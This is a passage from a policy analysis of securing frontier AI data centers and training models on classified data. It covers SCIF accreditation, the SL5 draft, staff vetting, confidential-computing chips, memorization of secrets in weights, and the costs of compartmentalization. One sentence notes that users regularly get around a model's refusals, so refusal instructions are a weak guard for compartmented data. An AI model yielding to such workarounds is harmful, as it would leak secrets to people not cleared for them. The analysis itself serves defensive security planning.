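| Acceptance by others | Other intelligence agencies must accept it if it has no waivers | No agency has to accept it |
| Classified information | Allowed, with the company's other approvals in place | Not allowed |

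Under the draft, the shielded racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The developer with the Secret finding about chemical weapons could not keep any of the report in a hall with such racks without the government's approval, even though the hall may be more secure than many SCIFs.

Government status also gives a site better access to equipment. Only the government and its contractors can get NSA-certified encryption devices or use a program for making chips in trusted factories. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs use both if the government cooperates.

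Someone who leaks classified information risks prosecution under laws made for that purpose, while a company protecting its own secrets depends mostly on contracts and trade-secret law. Stealing trade secrets can also lead to prison. Aschenbrenner thought that only the government could threaten leakers with imprisonment, but he also mentioned the arrest of a man accused of stealing AI code from Google.

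Accreditation would not make a SCIF suitable for model weights. ICD 705 does not limit how fast data can leave a server, and the accrediting official is responsible for the government's information rather than the company's. A developer that wanted to protect both would have to meet the requirements for each.

### Could the government accredit the site later?

A lab might build a private site first and seek classified work later. This could save time, but ICD 705 has no faster accreditation process for a room that a company has approved itself. The lab would still need a sponsor and a facility clearance, and the accrediting official would have to be satisfied with everything done at the site before the government became involved.

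The walls are the biggest risk. If the lab built them without an approved construction security plan and kept few records, the official could ask it to open the walls and look for hidden microphones. This would be expensive and annoying in an office, but in a server hall it could mean shutting down the machines for months.

A lab can reduce this risk by following the government's construction rules from the start and keeping full records, even if no official is overseeing the work. An official could still refuse to accept the result.

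TEMPEST protection is harder to get right in advance. According to Harris and Harris, the current defensive standards are classified, so a lab without a sponsor has to work from public documents. If it follows the SL5 draft, it may install more shielding than the government's review would require, and then need a waiver. Removable shielded racks should cause less trouble than metal in the walls.

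Some early choices are almost impossible to reverse, such as building a data center near a foreign consulate or accepting a major foreign investor. A lab should also give red zones separate power, cooling and fire systems from the rest of the building at the start, because separating them later could mean rebuilding much of the site. The SL5 draft leaves open how much of this equipment different red zones can share.

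Staffing could be the most painful problem. The private tiers do not require US citizenship, but the authors have not worked out how to screen foreign employees to the same standard. A SCIF would bar most of those employees from classified work. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad. Many have probably become US citizens since, but a lab that converted its main research area would probably lose some of the people it most needed in that area.

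The best plan is therefore to set aside a small part of the site for conversion, with its own walls, entrance, power, cooling and network. A few racks would be enough for most classified tests, and foreign researchers could keep working next door. If the lab's first government work did not involve SCI, it could aim for a closed area instead of a SCIF.

The computers should be easier to convert than the building. The SL5 draft uses the same NIST catalog of security controls as government systems, and a mapping to Impact Level 6 is planned for later versions. A lab could reuse much of its documentation when it applied for a system authorization. It would still have to show that no classified data could reach the rest of its private network.

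### Do SCIF rules suit a data hall?

ODNI wrote ICD 705 mainly for rooms where people read and talk. A hall of AI servers has few conversations to overhear, and its most valuable contents are files, which a thief might copy without physically breaking in.

Thiergart and colleagues use only the applicable subset of ICD 705. A lab worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys would apply a narrower subset than one also worried about sabotage, stolen research ideas or uncontrollable models. This makes sense because soundproofing matters far more where researchers talk than where servers run. But the draft does not set out the two subsets, and it describes all red zones as soundproofed. Thiergart and colleagues add that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and special supplements for AI data centers.

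Ordinary commercial standards do not fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed several and found that they were not designed with AI training in mind. For example, traditional security tools inspect data entering and leaving a building, while most traffic in a training cluster moves between its own chips, often too fast to inspect. The standards also rarely require enough protection against leaking signals. The foundation recommends supplementing existing standards, as the SL5 draft does. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), examines similar gaps and could give later versions of the SL5 draft a firmer basis.

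Supplements will not help much against attacks on equipment outside the secure walls. A SCIF can be out of use for a week without losing any secrets, but a developer whose training cluster is down for six months may lose a whole generation of models. The SL5 draft lists availability as a goal, but its requirements deal mostly with theft and tampering. Labs would need separate protection for electrical transformers and cooling plants, ideally designed by people who know how to attack them.

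### Can private vetting stop a spy?

A foreign service may find it easier to recruit an employee than to break into a secure facility. It can offer money or threaten relatives, and the employee may have passed every check years earlier. Private employers also have less information than government investigators, who can consult intelligence records. Privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where many AI developers are based, may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

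Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the strongest feasible private version of a clearance, but doubt that the tiers are enough. Their draft therefore limits what one traitor could do by requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. The limited connection would slow the theft even if both were spies. These measures do little to protect research ideas, which an employee can remember and explain to others. Dividing projects into compartments would help, but it would also keep researchers from useful knowledge.

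The paper suggests that labs may need government help with vetting staff, perhaps through classified contracts. Such contracts would not cover everyone, because the government grants clearances to people who need classified information, and an engineer who only guards a company's private weights does not need it. Vetting the whole staff would probably require a new law or another special arrangement.

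Harris and Harris are more optimistic about private checks. Their sources called the government's process too slow and said it ignored useful public and commercial information, such as advertising data from phones. They recommend using good private providers and issuing an executive order that would let the government recognize the results. Speed is an advantage, but they give no figures showing that private checks catch more spies. The best approach would probably combine private and government checks, with the government searching its own records for names that a company submits.

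Collecting so much personal information also creates a risk of theft. Aschenbrenner pointed out that hackers once took 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A foreign intelligence service that stole a lab's questionnaires would learn which employees had debts or relatives abroad, so the lab should protect those files almost as carefully as its weights.

### Chips that do not yet meet the standard

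Under the SL5 draft, AI chips would protect a model even if an attacker controlled the server around them. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the chip could decrypt it. RAND recommends this approach, called confidential computing, for the top two security levels. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, says the report strongly recommends the technology when it is available.

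Current chips provide only part of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell, some protections depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who compromised that processor might get around them. Commercial designs also assume that nobody will physically attack the chip. An attacker could also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data, and existing systems cannot prevent this.

Thiergart and colleagues offer two possible solutions. One is a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, in which the chip protects its own memory and checks that operations run in an approved order. The other is to bundle operations into larger programs that engineers have checked for leaks. Bundling would not need the chipmaker's help, but it would make the software harder to write. Labs have to persuade manufacturers to include most of the other features while a chip is still being designed, years before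 it goes on sale. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

A site could still open without them. Its walls, guards and air gap would keep most attackers away from the servers, but the site would have less protection against a disloyal technician or a component tampered with at the factory. It would be more secure than an ordinary data center but would not fully meet the SL5 draft.

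RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of site that could be built now with proven technology. The site would run finished models at SL5, using data diodes and components whose key security properties have been mathematically proved. Its software would be fixed, and few people could enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and trial projects. Engineers can check every program more easily when the software rarely changes, but research labs change their code every day. These labs are the main intended users of the SL5 draft, and they would have the hardest time adopting this design.

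## Training models in classified environments

A site that only runs finished models can keep the same software for months, whereas training changes the model itself. Training jobs vary widely in size. An agency might fine-tune a finished model on its classified data, train a smaller model from scratch, or carry out a frontier model's initial training (pretraining), which uses mostly public data.

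### Three sizes of training

As a rule of thumb, a training run takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. One rack of Grace Blackwell chips can perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. At a third of that speed, the rack performs about 6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. The model sizes below are illustrative.

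| Task | Weights used per token | Tokens | Operations | Time on one rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | 100 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | About 3 hours |
| Training a smaller model from scratch | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | About 12 days |
| Pretraining a frontier model | 500 billion | 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | About 80 years |

The fine-tuning example would cover about 1.5 million pages of reports. Training keeps several extra numbers in memory for every weight, so this example might need two or three racks, which would fit in a small server hall. The pretraining example would take 833 racks about five weeks. The newest models probably need longer, since developers follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and a program scores the results.

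Training from scratch makes the most sense for data that was mostly absent from commercial models' training, such as radar signals. A model with 10 billion weights would be far behind the frontier at general reasoning, but the agency would know everything that went into it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the June memorandum that replaced Biden's, lets agencies develop AI internally when security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

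### The Pentagon's plan of March 2026

In March 2026 an unnamed US defense official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes this as the first known sign that language model developers might train on classified data. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data.

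Training would take place in a data center accredited for classified projects, where staff would pair a copy of the developer's model with government data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which quotes the original article, attributes this description to two people familiar with such operations. The Pentagon would still own the data, though the developer's employees might see it in rare cases if they had the right clearance. An official said the Pentagon would first try training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

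Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants because both had recently signed agreements with the Pentagon. All three accounts are based on the same article, and the Pentagon did not comment on it.

Keeping the developer's staff away from the data would protect secrets but make the training harder. Engineers who fine-tune a model normally read many of the examples, because a batch of duplicated or wrongly labeled reports can spoil the result. Under this plan, cleared government staff or contractors would have to read the examples instead and describe any problems to the developer's engineers.

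Ownership of the new weights could also cause problems. They would combine the developer's most valuable property with the government's secrets, so neither side could freely give them to anyone else. The published accounts make clear who owns the data but not who owns the trained model.

### What has happened since

In June, Palantir and Nvidia offered agencies a way to train models without relying on a developer of closed models. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can train Nemotron, the company's family of open models, on isolated systems and keep full ownership of the resulting weights. Ownership is easier to agree on for a modified Nemotron than for a modified ChatGPT because anyone can download Nemotron.

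Agencies could then keep improving the models with new data and users' feedback. This would help catch errors, but analysts' feedback often includes their questions, so the weights could gradually encode what each office is investigating. Nvidia, which sells the chips that would run the customized models, describes them as "frontier-quality" but gives no test results.

The classified cloud that CoreWeave and Leidos announced in July would also offer training, but CoreWeave (2026) says the cloud's size would depend on agencies' requirements and federal appropriations. Amazon promotes its Secret-level service for contractors for training models on sensitive operational information.

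The June memorandum gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to produce a plan for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing. The plan was to include new high-security AI facilities if Congress funded them. No such plan appears to be public. As of early December 2026, no agency or developer seems to have confirmed training a commercial language model on classified data, though agencies could have trained open models on it without disclosing this.

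Agencies would also have to replace fine-tuned models often. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said the leading model can change every month, Vincent reports. Each time the Pentagon adopts a better model, engineers would have to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests. An agency with clean, well-documented training data could do this in days of computing, although approving the new model might take much longer.

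### Why weights inherit a classification

During training, software compares the model's prediction of each token with the real one and adjusts the weights to make the real one more likely. The model cannot infer an intelligence agent's real name from general knowledge, so these adjustments tend to store it, even though it improves far fewer predictions than a rule of grammar does. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered more than 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that had appeared in only one document.

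No one can inspect a trillion weights and redact the classified information they contain. Testers might ask 10,000 questions without getting a secret, but the next question could still produce one. The official responsible for the system therefore has good reason to protect the model at the highest classification level of its training data, and under every special category that applies to that data. The same applies to backups and to checkpoints, the copies of the weights that engineers save every few hours in case a training run fails.

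Differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training, offers a partial mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, adding or removing one document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the engineers choose. With ε = 1, that limit is about 2.7. For a secret that appears in 20 reports, however, the limit rises to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. Important secrets tend to appear in many reports. Engineers can choose a smaller ε, but the extra noise makes the model worse.

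A developer that allows this kind of training therefore cannot put the improved weights into its public product. It also cannot safely train the public product on the classified model's answers, which may repeat the same secrets. It could still use general lessons, such as how many passes through the data worked best, once a reviewer confirmed that they revealed nothing classified.

A model's classification can also rise after training. A model trained on thousands of Secret reports might combine them into a conclusion that the government classifies as Top Secret. A blog post hosted by Canisius University considers using a Top Secret model to check a Secret model's answers. If the checker found Top Secret information in even one answer, the Secret model would itself become Top Secret. Its operators would have to take it offline at once and begin cleaning the machines, even if thousands of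 people were using the model.

### One model and many compartments

People with the same clearance are often not allowed to see the same secrets. German quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the AI infrastructure company Unstructured, as saying that if every analyst's assistant knows everything, "compartmentalization goes out the window." An analyst who works on Iraq could then ask for the real names of American agents in Asia. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a similar concern about the March plan, in which one model might serve the whole Pentagon.

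Instructing the model to refuse questions about compartments the user can't access is a weak defense, because people regularly find ways around a model's refusals. An agency could limit use of the model to people with access to every compartment in the training data, but few people have such broad access.

The agency could also train a separate model for each set of permissions. Ten compartments give 1,023 combinations, so in practice it would have to choose a few common ones.

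A cheaper method is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on for each compartment. In low-rank adaptation, engineers represent the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. A grid of 10,000 by 10,000 contains 100 million numbers, while two thin grids of 10,000 by 16 contain 320,000, about 0.3 percent as many. The server would load only the add-ons that a user's permissions allow, and staff could delete one without changing the original model. But two add-ons trained separately may work badly together, which is a problem for an analyst who must connect information from two compartments.

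Retrieval, which supplies documents with each question instead of training on them, avoids most of these difficulties. A retrieval system can check a person's permissions each time, and staff can correct or remove a document the same day. Training is better for skills that do not fit in a prompt, such as recognizing a type of vehicle in thousands of radar images. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German that the choice is a Catch-22, since a model that learns too little cannot do its job. Many agencies could probably avoid this problem by training models on format and method while keeping names, places and sources in the document library.

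The June memorandum calls for agencies to share data and models across separate protected networks. Sharing a model trained on one well-defined type of image would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to share a model trained on a mixture of intelligence reports, because each receiving agency would have to restrict it to people approved for the whole mixture.

### The secure walls of a 100-megawatt cluster

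Fine-tuning needs only a few racks, so the cost of building a SCIF matters most for pretraining. At 120 kilowatts per Grace Blackwell rack, a cluster with 100 megawatts of computing equipment would have 833 racks and about 60,000 GPUs. At 50 square feet per rack, including space for aisles, pumps and network equipment, the secure hall would cover about 42,000 square feet. Transformers and cooling plants can stay outside the secure walls.

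According to the Army Corps of Engineers' 2012 figures, a shielded SCIF costs an extra $606 per square foot, including security oversight, or about $25 million for this hall.

The computers cost far more than the SCIF premium. Amazon's expansion plan implies a cost of about $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts. If two-thirds of that pays for chips and servers, they cost about $2.5 billion, or $3 million per rack, and the premium adds 1 percent.

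The Corps' figures are old and describe a much smaller room with ordinary power and cooling. Filters for 100 megawatts of power could be expensive, and supervised workers install pipes slowly. A tenfold premium allows generously for these problems and is still only 10 percent of the price of the chips and servers.

The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). The same assumptions give the following results for a site of that size.

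| | 100 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 833 | 7,883 |
| Secure floor area | 42,000 square feet | 394,000 square feet |
| SCIF premium | $25 million | $240 million |
| Tenfold premium | $250 million | $2.4 billion |
| Chips and servers | $2.5 billion | $24 billion |

The larger hall would have about half the floor area of the operations building the NSA plans to build to SCIF standards at Fort Meade, though the NSA building will need much less power.

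Waiting for official reviews could cost more than building the walls. If the smaller cluster's chips and servers lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $42 million a month. Leaving them idle for the ten months that reviews can take would waste about $420 million. A developer could avoid some of this loss by delaying delivery until the hall was nearly ready, but it would still need somewhere else to train its next model in the meantime.

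### Finding enough cleared researchers

Pretraining runs day and night, and some faults need an expert within minutes. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave, so ten posts would require about 50 cleared engineers. A large developer could find that many citizens, but background checks can take months or years, and the engineers who know the training system best may not qualify.

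By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The measure counts researchers by where they earned their undergraduate degrees and covers roughly the top fifth of the field, so it does not give the share at any American lab. Some of these researchers will have become US citizens, but close relatives in China could still complicate their background checks.

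In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including those living in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. A developer planning a classified project would have more time to reorganize its teams, but the nationality restriction would be permanent.

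Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five security levels, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI lab does not require direct access to a frontier model's weights. Foreign researchers could therefore design the model and write much of its code outside the classified site, then hand the work to cleared colleagues. This would probably be good enough for a routine run, but it would work less well when training became unstable for no obvious reason, because the person most likely to recognize the cause might not be allowed to inspect the run.

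Location could make hiring even harder. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The June memorandum is meant to bring in more help through higher pay for technical staff, government assistance with vetting at willing companies, and a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Reservists could advise on a difficult training run, but a project lasting several months needs people on site every day.

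### Data, code and broken parts

Copying the training data into an isolated site is fairly easy. Fifty trillion tokens of text take up roughly 200 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit data diode could carry in about two days. Large video collections would take months on the same link, so staff would probably bring them in on drives.

Checking the data is harder. If the collection contains 10 billion documents and automatic filters flag one in 10,000 as suspicious, people must review a million documents. At one minute each, that would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. A classified project would have to choose between a slow review and a less thorough one.

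Reinforcement learning creates more traffic into a classified site because models that learn to program or do research may practice with software libraries, websites and other models that score their work. Engineers would have to copy all of these into the site and keep the copies current. A model that practiced only on old copies might struggle with the latest tools after release.

Hardware also breaks often at this scale. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 60,000 would have one about every 50 minutes. Software can restart most runs automatically from a checkpoint, but technicians still have to replace faulty parts.

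A classified data center needs cleared or escorted technicians and may have to destroy any broken part that could retain data, while a commercial one can let the manufacturer's technicians in and send broken parts back. If 5 percent of the GPUs failed in a year and none could be returned, the operator would lose 3,000 GPUs. At about $42,000 each, including a share of the server, replacing them would cost about $125 million a year, or five times the original SCIF premium. A trusted method for clearing data from failed chips could save much of that.

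### Training across several sites

A developer that could not find enough power at one site might want to split a training run among several classified sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, each exchange involves about two terabytes. With a step every ten seconds, the connection between sites would have to carry at least 1.6 terabits per second through approved encryption devices.

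Training across several classified sites would be easier if the sites exchanged data less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that small language models learned about as well as in ordinary training when separate groups of chips worked alone for 500 steps at a time. At ten seconds per step, the sites would exchange data about every 83 minutes, and a 100-gigabit-per-second encrypted link could carry two terabytes in under three minutes. However, frontier models are far larger than those tested, and all the sites would need the same approvals.

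Training would be harder to spread across private sites under the SL5 draft, because the draft severely limits the data that can leave their weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative option, that couriers could carry encrypted drives between sites once a day during reinforcement learning. Government sites don't have this limit on outgoing data, so classified training may be easier to spread out.

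### How much research would slow down

Isolation slows research more when experiments are short. If security staff need a day to scan and approve each change to the code, a week-long experiment takes eight days, which is tolerable. An hour-long experiment also has to wait a day, so researchers who normally try several ideas in an afternoon would get far less done.

Most early experiments should stay outside the classified environment. Researchers could test ideas on small models and bring in only the changes that worked. But some problems appear only at full scale, and fixing those inside would be slow. Leopold Aschenbrenner has estimated that American labs could keep their lead at 90 percent of normal speed. That seems optimistic for a lab that does all its research in isolation, but more plausible for one that isolates only its largest runs.

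AI agents could reduce the loss. An agent already running inside the site can write and test code without a clearance, and its work does not have to cross the air gap. But many agents would use a lot of the site's computing power, and cleared staff would still have to review their work.

### What national laboratories already run

The nuclear weapons laboratories have run classified supercomputers for decades. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is a good comparison because it uses chips that can also train AI models. It has about 44,500 AMD accelerators and cost around $600 million. It drew nearly 30 megawatts when it topped the Top500 list of supercomputers in November 2024.

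El Capitan could in theory train a recent but no longer leading model. Its accelerators have a combined peak of about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At a third of its peak speed, El Capitan could perform that many operations in about two weeks. The 100-megawatt cluster would be more than three times as fast as El Capitan, and Colossus 2 uses over 30 times as much power as El Capitan.

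Livermore also spent about $100 million to raise the power available for computing from 45 to 85 megawatts and expand cooling to match. A classified site can therefore support a cluster close to 100 megawatts, but Livermore already had guards, cleared technicians and a permanent government mission. Even so, more than five years passed between the contract for El Capitan in 2019 and its first classified work in 2025.

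Weapons scientists' normal work is easier to run in isolation than AI research. They use simulation programs that laboratories have developed over many years, and most of their data comes from the laboratories. An AI developer changes its training code much more often and collects data from all over the internet.

Livermore let researchers use El Capitan for unclassified science before moving it to a classified network. Los Alamos did the same with Venado, which later received OpenAI's weights. This gave manufacturers and outside scientists a chance to find faults while access was easier. A developer could similarly pretrain a model before any classified data arrived, copy the weights out, and then close the network for fine-tuning. The accrediting official would still want to control who entered the hall during the open period. Reopening the network for the next frontier model would mean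 clearing every drive that had held classified data.

### Should frontier training move inside?

The main argument for moving training into classified facilities is that a stolen model could be very valuable to the thief. If a model can do most of the work of improving AI, a foreign intelligence service that copies its weights gets years of research at once. The government can also vet staff and encrypt data in ways that private companies cannot. A secure data hall would add perhaps 1 to 10 percent to the price of the chips and servers, which is small compared with the value of the model.

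Agencies would also depend less on private companies' decisions. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the government relies on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". If a supplier refused to cooperate, the government could develop a replacement at a training site it controlled, although it would still need people with the skills to do so.

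Pretraining uses mostly public data, so it usually does not need a classified computer. A company also cannot have its privately funded model weights classified, or get its data hall accredited without a sponsor.

Removing the finished model from the classified environment could be even harder, because nobody can confirm that its weights contain no classified information. Even a model pretrained only on public text might have to stay there if the computer network used to train it had ever held classified data. The developer would then have spent billions of dollars on a model it could sell only to the government.

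A private site with similar physical security would provide much of the protection of a classified one while letting the developer keep its foreign researchers and commercial customers. It would lack government vetting and some of the best equipment, but a voluntary partnership of the kind the June memorandum proposes could supply part of what is missing. The arguments against classified pretraining are therefore stronger than those for it when a company still sells its best models to the public.

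They would weaken if a lab stopped selling those models and used them mainly for its own research. The lab would lose few customers by keeping the weights inside the classified facility, and its agents could continue most of the work there. But it would still have to exclude every researcher who could not get a clearance.
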